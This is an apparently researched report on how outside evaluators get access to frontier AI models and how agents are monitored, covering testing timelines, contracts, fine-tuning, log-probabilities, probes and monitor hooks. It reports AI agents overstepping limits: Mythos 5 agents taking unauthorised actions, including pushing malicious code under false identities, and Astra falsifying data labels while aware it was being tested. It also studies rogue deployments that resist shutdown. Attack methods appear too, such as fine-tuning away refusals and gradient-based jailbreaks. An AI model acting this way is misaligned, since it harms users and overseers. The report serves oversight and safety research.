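Developers do not routinely publish how long outside evaluators had for testing. Most of the earlier figures in the table below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), which compiles quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and the compiler spot-checked it, so these figures are less certain than those taken directly from OpenAI, METR and SecureBio. The two rows on Anthropic's Mythos models rely on *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Dates are the month of release or of the evaluation.

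| Date | Developer and model | Evaluator | Access | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed outside groups | Black-box access to a checkpoint | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | METR | Before release | 6 days | miclchen |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | miclchen |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Details not given | About a week | miclchen |
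| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | METR | Before release | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release | About three weeks of testing | miclchen |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo | Before release; UK AISI had an early snapshot | Under a week | miclchen |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Checkpoint | Two weeks | miclchen |
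| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before release | 8 days (UK AISI), one week (CAISI) | miclchen |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo | Before release; Apollo had two checkpoints | 3 working days (UK AISI), one week (CAISI), not given (Apollo) | miclchen |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, best internal models | METR | Raw chain of thought and non-public information | One-month assessment window | METR |
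| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints | 8 days | miclchen |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought | Not given | METR |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Provider's cyber safeguards off | Not given | Ticong |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | None | Ticong |
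| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Near-final version, with visible chain of thought for two days | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Helpful-only, classifiers-off and safeguarded versions | Not given | OpenAI |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Railfree, classifiers-off and fully safeguarded versions | 18 days from access to final report | SecureBio |

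The durations aren't strictly comparable. An evaluator given access a week before launch may not have tested for the full week, and for o3 the developer and the evaluator counted the days differently. Still, most of the access periods are short. Among the pre-release tests with exact dates, only GPT-5's comes close to the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice.

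Evaluators haven't been given more time as models have become more capable, either. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Apollo had three days to test it for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this and the limited time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It couldn't compare Astra's awareness of testing with Sol's because, unlike METR, it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

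In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. More time would have helped in both cases, if it came after the developer had stopped changing the model.

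### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all the documented cases. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions weeks of black-box testing but no exact duration. The only Meta case in the table is METR's study of internal models. METR also names Amazon among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with.

Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer appears in METR's list of partners or in miclchen's compilation. Someone may still have tested their models before release, because METR lists only its own partners and miclchen includes only models with a published duration. Several Chinese labs also publish their models' weights. An evaluator can download such a model, read its full reasoning and train away its refusals without asking for an endpoint, but only after release.

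### Access for government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI can bring expertise and classified knowledge that a private evaluator may lack, but they too have depended on developers' cooperation. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, data from its classifiers and internal security information. It used their findings to change its defences.

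A year later, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong. Like Mythos 5, it shares its underlying model with a version on general sale, in this case Fable 5.1. UK AISI could therefore test the underlying model through a public endpoint after release, but Fable's safeguards would block some of the most important questions. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but that doesn't fully explain the decision, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite the same restriction.

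In its tests of Mythos 5, UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code past the maintainer of a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the incidents, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. There is no public evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for this reason.

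A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it can come under political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office was receiving informal reports from staff at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

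### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in November 2025. The contracts let evaluators use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and reveals no confidential information, and if OpenAI approves the text in writing before anyone else sees it.

The broad definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and any work the evaluator produced using that model. Versions and snapshots count as separate models, so results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model could stay confidential after the public version is released. These results are often what justified special access. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. One excerpt also makes the terms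 of the agreement confidential, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI to learn what evaluators have signed.

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Evaluators see unreleased products, and a developer that feared leaks would show them less. A model's raw reasoning could help a competitor train its own model, and a detailed biology result could help an attacker. METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive intellectual property. When OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR understood informally that they were looking only for such material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone.

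METR nevertheless warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same two teams had also reviewed and approved METR's GPT-5 report, which METR then described as a unique arrangement among the reports on its website. An informal understanding works only as long as both sides honour it, and the contract would matter most if an evaluator found something that threatened a launch. OpenAI's published terms let it review for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. In October 2026, Stan relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

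OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment lets organisations without large donors do the work, and OpenAI promises that it never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the client. But a critical evaluator still has no guarantee of getting the next contract or early access to the next model. Evaluators that refuse payment have no guarantee of early access either.

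### METR's attempt at looser terms

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, with raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and the pace of progress. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against shutdown efforts.

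Because the assessment covered companies' internal use of AI, METR didn't have to finish before a product launch. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve its text.

METR disclosed the concessions it made in return. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company started and dropped out. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly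 relevant to its main assessment, and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such decisions. METR thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

### Do companies act on the findings?

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and specialist organisations. The reports were published between March 2023 and August 2026 and contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

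The team then checked whether the company had credited the finding and publicly described a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. They found no such response for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

This doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, since a developer may fix a fault quietly or describe the fix without crediting the evaluator. The study also would not count a fix that only the evaluator describes, as in SecureBio's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out too late to be included. OpenAI has sometimes kept a better record. When outside experts reviewed its methods for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it published which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others.

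The study also combines evaluators that had special access with others that used public models, so its headline figure can't show whether companies respond more often to evaluators they invite. A higher response rate for invited evaluators would be unsurprising, since they report directly to the company before launch. But their contracts can also keep both the finding and the response confidential.

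Governments did not make up for the missing company responses. The team found records of policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

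## Probabilities, fine-tuning and model internals through an API

Even evaluators with special endpoints mostly work with text, which shows only what a model produced on one occasion. Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, activations and gradients can reveal more. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can provide some of this access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Log-probabilities

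When a provider returns log-probabilities, it sends numbers its server has already calculated to choose each token. A tester gets a log-probability for each token in the answer by adding a setting to an ordinary request. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the tester can also ask for up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position.

If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, as in the earlier example, a tester who can't see the model's probabilities has only a 63% chance of seeing that answer in 10,000 samples. The chance of missing it in *n* samples is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 30,000. A tester who runs 30,000 samples and never sees the answer can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If a million users a day sent that prompt, up to about 100 of them could get the answer.

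Now suppose that the answer is five tokens long and that the interface can score text the tester supplies. The server runs the prompt and the answer through the model once and returns the probability of each token, given everything before it. If those probabilities are 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the whole answer is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

In practice the server returns logarithms, here −1.61, −2.30, −1.39, −1.61 and −2.30. The tester adds them to get −9.21 and converts the total back to 0.0001. This one call replaces 30,000 and is more precise, because 30,000 samples would typically contain zero to six of the dangerous answers.

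Many APIs don't allow this, because they score only the tokens that the model generates. OpenAI's chat interface works this way. The tester can read the first token's probability from one call, since any token with at least a 5% chance must be among the top 20. But to read the fifth token's probability, the tester needs a response that happens to begin with the first four, which would take about 1,000 calls on average (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.001). That is fewer calls than plain sampling needs, but far more than one.

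The calculation also covers only one wording. A model could phrase the same dangerous advice in millions of ways, each with a negligible probability, and their combined probability could be substantial, so a low score for one sentence is weak evidence of safety. Scoring works best when the possible answers are short and fixed, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.4, its answer in a single run will be right or wrong by chance, but a tester can calculate the 0.4 from the log-probability.

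Hidden reasoning causes a deeper problem, because the probabilities in a reasoning model's answer depend on the chain of thought it wrote first. Suppose one chain in 10,000 ends with a decision to sabotage the user's task, which makes sabotage almost certain, and the rest make it almost impossible. The answer's log-probabilities would look harmless until the tester sampled a bad chain, so the tester would again need about 30,000 samples.

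Providers have been withdrawing log-probabilities from their strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra launched in September without them and without the settings for adjusting how the server samples tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Testers can therefore measure probabilities only on the less capable models in that family, and only with reasoning off, which may change the models' behavior.

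Requests for token probabilities can fail even when the documentation says they are supported. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI, in July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". About a year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer returned them. The change would have prevented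 a researcher from finishing a study that relied on log-probabilities, and at least one customer had no warning of it. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then began returning an error.

Anthropic does not provide log-probabilities for its Claude models. Providers have a security reason to withhold them, because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can get all of its probabilities, including those for text they supply.

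### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The tester uploads a file of prompts with the answers the model should learn to give, chooses a base model and starts a training job. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists the calls a program can make to create, pause, resume or cancel a job and to follow its progress. When the job is done, the tester gets the name of a new model and can send it requests in the usual way, but the provider keeps the new weights.

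Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that a model's refusals hide. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers got past the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. A developer's helpful-only model serves a similar purpose, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer removed the refusals thoroughly. With fine-tuning, evaluators can remove refusals themselves and concentrate on the subject they are testing.

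A better score after fine-tuning can be ambiguous. If a tester trains a model on virology papers and it then answers more virology questions correctly, it may have learned the answers from the papers rather than already knowing them. Testers can guard against this by using very few examples, or by training on unrelated text and checking whether the score still rises.

Ordinary fine-tuning services may also be unsuitable for safety tests. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, because a provider that screens training files for harmful content would reject the files these tests need. A tester who also controlled the loss function, the formula that defines what training rewards and penalises, could penalise every refusal without writing a good answer to each dangerous question.

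OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to start.
- On July 2, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models underneath them.

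The service had already fallen behind the models that most concern safety researchers. A customer complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, that ordinary fine-tuning covered only versions of GPT-4.1 and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning only o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down in October 2026. Microsoft's Azure cloud offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, when Charnock and colleagues published their study in January.

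There is a safety argument for closing such services, because attackers can use them as easily as testers can to strip out a model's refusals. But fine-tuning tests would still be useful for a model that no customer can fine-tune, because they show what a thief could do with stolen weights and may indicate how much a clever enough prompt could get out of the model.

### Activations and gradients

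As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, the activations, to the next. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released with downloadable weights, each of the 32 layers passes on 4,096 numbers per token. A 1,000-token conversation produces about 131 million numbers, or some 260 megabytes, while the text itself takes up a few kilobytes. A tester with access to activations sends a prompt, specifies which layers and tokens to read, and gets back the corresponding activations.

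Activations are of little use until the tester finds a pattern in them. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. The tester might collect activations from hundreds of honest answers and hundreds of deliberate lies, train the probe to tell them apart, and then run it on new answers. Charnock and colleagues cite work that found internal representations of lying and honesty in roughly this way. A reliable probe could flag a lie that reads as sincere. It might also detect that a model has recognised a test even if its chain of thought doesn't mention one.

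A probe shows only that a pattern in the activations accompanies lying. To find out whether the pattern influences the model's answers, the tester has to change the activations as the model runs and see whether the answers change. That requires permission to edit activations as well as read them, which is much riskier for the developer because someone who can edit them can also suppress the model's refusals.

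To get gradients, the tester sends a prompt and a target answer. The server runs the model forwards, compares its output with the target, and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each input number would raise or lower the target's probability. One well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of filler tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to pick replacements for them that should make the model more likely to comply. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish that a person guessing at prompts would be unlikely to write.

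OpenAI's reference for chat requests has settings for log-probabilities but none for activations or gradients. Yet Anthropic already reads activations from every exchange in its live traffic, using a probe in its classifiers. Charnock and colleagues consider activations and gradients the most sensitive information an evaluator can get, because they make the model easier to reverse-engineer.

### Does deeper access find more?

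In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box audits, largely by citing known failures. In 2025 Che and colleagues measured how much more a tester could find with deeper access, and they have released 64 of their models, which lets others check the results. Stephen Casper worked on both papers and on Charnock's, so much of the argument and much of the evidence for deeper access come from overlapping groups.

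Che and colleagues argued that testers should attack a model with more than the prompts users can type, just as engineers design a structure to carry several times its expected load.

The team started with the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B and tried to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a body of knowledge, and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding one model published by other researchers brought the total to 65.

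They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for text to put in the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by changing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. They measured accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the results for the best checkpoint from each method, with a separate score (out of 1) for the quality of the model's conversation.

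| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
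| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between unlearning the biology and keeping other abilities. A tester with only the five prompt attacks would have raised the model's biology score from 26% to 28% and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that held up fairly well, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

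The attacks seem to have recovered old knowledge rather than taught the models new biology. No tampering score in the table is higher than 71%, about where the original model started. The fine-tuning was also light, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The team also tested the models against a prompt attack that UK AI Security Institute staff kept secret from their co-authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. This is probably the study's most useful result for testers of closed models. If fine-tuning usually works at least as well as prompting, a model that stays safe after fine-tuning is likely to withstand prompts nobody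 has thought of yet.

The comparison may understate the disadvantage of a tester who sees only text. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to choose their words, and a third used the model's probabilities. Only the other two, a human-written prompt and a method that automatically refines its prompts, could run on an endpoint that returns just text.

Tampering added less when the team used it to predict how vulnerable a model would be to prompt attacks. Predictions based on four other prompt attacks correlated at 0.77 with the actual results. When the team could also choose from the tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83. A tester who already had several strong prompt attacks would therefore have made a fair prediction without deeper access.

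All these results come from versions of one open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and they may not carry over to closed models. The leading closed models are generally much larger, reason before they answer and are used with separate classifiers. The main experiment also tested unlearning, whereas the safeguards on closed models rely heavily on refusals. The team ran a second experiment on nine Llama models, eight of which other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicted success with the other. The GPT-3.5 experiment shows that fine-tuning can undo refusals in a closed model too, though that model is several generations old.

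A tampering test can also make a closed model look more dangerous than it is, because users can't access the fine-tuned version and there may be no prompt that gets the same knowledge out of the ordinary one. A bad result after fine-tuning is direct evidence of risk in an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights and do the same, but for a closed model the tester has to argue that someone could steal the weights or find an equivalent prompt. Deeper tests are therefore best used alongside black-box tests of the finished product, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as the minimum for an informative audit.

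### Experiments on a remote model

The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most universities can spare for researchers studying their internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared service that runs the models for these researchers. The paper also reports a survey of machine-learning papers, which found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals.

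NNsight is a free tool that extends PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI. A researcher uses it to write an experiment on an ordinary computer, for example to read the activations at layer 20, double some of them and record how the answer changes. NNsight turns these steps into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points in the model where each one belongs, and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF, which already has the model loaded on its own chips, runs the model, performs the operations at the specified points and returns the results. Because the graph is separate from the running model, many researchers can share one copy of the model without hosting it themselves.

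*eDIF* (2025) describes a European version with a compatible design. The service queues requests and assigns them, in order of arrival, to a group of Nvidia processors. Researchers can use it to change a model's parameters as well as its activations.

These services show that outsiders can run detailed experiments on a model through an API. Closed models still have no public equivalent, only partly for technical reasons. NDIF can let researchers request almost any internal number because the weights of its models are already public, so even a request for a whole layer of parameters reveals nothing secret. On a closed model, that request would be theft of part of the weights, and a series of harmless-looking requests could together have the same result. A developer would have to limit what each experiment could return and watch for combinations that revealed too much. Secure enclaves, which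 are protected areas of hardware, might eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations first.

Misuse is another obstacle. A public service that let users edit activations would also let them switch off refusals, so a developer that screens its users with classifiers could hardly offer it to them. Misuse is much less of a concern with evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which have already received versions of OpenAI's models without the usual safeguards. The main added risk of giving them this access is to OpenAI's trade secrets.

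Providing access to activations and gradients would also cost developers money. Commercial servers process many customers' requests together and are designed to produce text quickly, so pausing to copy or edit activations would slow them down. Computing gradients takes more memory and a backward calculation that ordinary use doesn't require. A developer would probably have to set aside separate machines for outside researchers and staff to supervise the work, and few paying customers would want the service.

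A narrower service would avoid some of these problems. A tester could upload labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, have the developer train a probe on the model's activations, and get back only the probe's score for each new answer. This would be a limited version of Shevlane's 2022 scheme for running outsiders' analysis tools on a private model. The activations would stay on the developer's servers, and the tester couldn't use the service to suppress refusals. But testers could investigate only the questions the developer had planned for, and they couldn't inspect the activations behind an odd score.

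## Interfaces for monitoring models in use

Testers learn only about the conversations they start, even if they can read a model's activations. Observers need other interfaces to see how the public, office staff and unattended agents use a model every day. Developers have built these interfaces mainly for the businesses that pay for that use. The simplest return a few scores for a piece of text, while the most powerful make an agent wait until outside software approves its next action.

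### Scores for text

OpenAI's free Moderation API takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. A higher score means the moderation model is more confident the content belongs in the category. A customer can submit text by itself or request scores along with a model's answer. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, because the API doesn't block anything. If a product shows answers as the model writes them, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, when the user may already have read the harmful part.

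The scores are easy to misread. A model's refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing to help with. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, so an image sent alone always scores 0 in them. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the moderation model, so a customer that blocks everything above 0.8 may block more or less after an upgrade.

Moderation also covers the instructions an agent gives to its tools, but an agent can do serious damage with inoffensive language. For example, a command to delete a company's customer records fits none of the 13 categories.

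### Identifiers for end users

A developer can't notice that one person has sent 50 alarming requests in a week unless it knows which requests came from the same person. When a business resells a model inside its own product, the developer normally sees only the business's account. A safety identifier is a code that the business attaches to each request so the developer can tell the business's users apart.

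OpenAI advises businesses to create the code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing applies a formula that always turns the same input into the same string but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then link a person's requests without learning who the person is. The protection is limited because anyone who has the username or address and knows the formula can compute the string and look for a match.

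When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policies, it can block that user's identifier without blocking the business's other users. It can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistake is hard to correct. Identifiers are optional, and a business has to send them separately to each of OpenAI's APIs. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service for businesses that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Vercel's gateway. In both cases, the identifiers help the developer monitor users but don't give outside researchers any information.

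### Logs for business customers

A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant may later have to show who used it and for what. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an activity feed that records logins, new chats, file uploads and administrative changes. Events appear within a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years. The feed also records when an Anthropic employee accesses the customer's data, so customers can monitor the developer to some extent.

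The feed contains no prompts or answers. Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can get those with a different key, along with transcripts of many sessions with two of Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Cowork. The transcripts include the agent's tool calls and their results but not its chain of thought, so a security team could see that an agent had deleted a folder but would have to guess why.

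Businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's API get much less. The Compliance API gives them administrative events but no prompts or answers, so they have to log conversations in their own software. It also leaves out Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and sessions under zero data retention. Some customers can switch the feed off. Anthropic records who did so, but the customer can't recover most of the activity from while it was off.

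OpenAI divides access similarly. According to an update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the company moved its compliance data in December 2025 to a platform that exports unalterable log files within minutes. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that connects to these logs, notes that they don't cover applications that customers build on OpenAI's API.

### Approval before an agent acts

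Logs help investigators after something has gone wrong. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, can also require approval from a customer's chosen security software each time an agent tries to use a tool.

Microsoft gives developers a worked example. A user tells an agent to email a customer, and the agent asks which one. The user answers "John Doe", and the agent looks up his address. Before the agent sends the email, Copilot Studio sends the outside monitor a request containing:

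- the user's message, the recent conversation and the results of earlier tools, including John Doe's address
- the agent's reason for choosing the email tool ("User wants to notify customer")
- a description of the tool and the exact values the agent plans to give it
- codes for the agent, the user, their organisations and the conversation

The main recipient in the planned values is correct, but the agent has also put hacker@evil.com in the BCC field, which would send that address a hidden copy. Nobody in the conversation asked for this. The monitor replies with an instruction to block the action, a numeric code and a short explanation that the BCC field contains a noncompliant address. The agent stops and tells the user about the block. If the monitor had approved the email, the user would have seen no sign of the check.

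If the monitor doesn't answer within one second, the agent goes ahead with its action, such as sending an email. Microsoft's guide for administrators, which covers a preview version, says administrators can choose to block the action when the monitor is late or returns an error. A later note in the same guide says the agent proceeds after one second and doesn't mention this option, and neither do the instructions for developers. A customer that relies on blocking would be wise to test it by switching off its monitor.

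Both settings have a drawback. Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day and the monitor fails to respond in time on 1% of them. With the default setting, 100,000 actions a day go ahead unchecked. With the stricter one, the agents abandon 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them legitimate. The default might suit an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but it would hardly suit one that transfers money. The time limit also restricts what a monitor can do. A list of forbidden addresses or a small classifier can easily respond within a second, but a human reviewer can't.

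Some monitors use only part of the information they get. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* says the security company's product analyses the tool's name and the planned values but ignores the conversation. A rule against unfamiliar addresses could still catch the hidden copy, but if the agent had sent John Doe's invoice to another genuine customer, only the conversation would have revealed the mistake. CrowdStrike also notes that the interface can only allow or block a whole action, so a monitor can't delete the BCC address and let the rest of the email through. It also can't inspect a tool's output, because the check comes before the tool runs.

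Claude Code has more than 30 points at which a customer can attach a hook. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of an agent about to run "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code passes the command to the customer's script, which finds the forbidden text and replies "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason, so the agent can try something else. If the script runs but returns no decision, the command still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission checks. A hook can also call an outside web service, but a failure or timeout there doesn't block the command.

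Anthropic lets administrators install hooks for a whole organisation. Individual users can't disable them, which matters because hooks would be of little use to a security department if employees could remove them. The hooks also apply to any subagents that the main agent starts.

### Alerts after an agent acts

OpenAI runs its misalignment monitoring itself and tells the customer about a problem afterwards. Each alert falls under one of four types of concern: an agent may have transferred data, accessed data or destroyed something without the user intending it, or the concern is "other".

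The first message contains only an alert number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the type of concern, the model's name and codes for the request and response. The alert contains no transcript, so the software then has to find the agent's actions in the customer's own records. The alert's one-line reason only describes the type of concern, and is blank for requests under zero data retention. OpenAI says that someone should review the agent's work after an alert, but that the alert doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

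Customers can get different protection for the same model, depending on how their software connects to it. OpenAI doesn't run this monitor on requests through its Chat Completions API. It monitors requests through its Responses API, but can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses one of three methods of preserving the conversation's context. Someone using ChatGPT can sometimes read the findings and let a paused task continue, as OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains. An API customer can't resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm may mean losing the whole task.

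### A common format for records

A company that uses agents from several developers gets records in several formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines standard formats for data about running software, has been writing conventions for generative AI. These conventions set standard labels for details such as an agent's name and identifier, so one program can search records from different developers, but they don't give anyone access to those records.

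In April 2026 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development", and by June the project had moved its generative AI fields to a separate repository. Software that follows the conventions doesn't have to record what people type, because *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that stores chat history opt-in. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could capture prompts to let users turn this off, partly because people may type sensitive information.

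Claude Code and Cowork can stream OpenTelemetry data to a customer's own systems while an agent is working, whereas Anthropic's Compliance API supplies transcripts afterwards. The two sets of records share user and organisation identifiers, so a customer can combine them.

### Why most alerts are false

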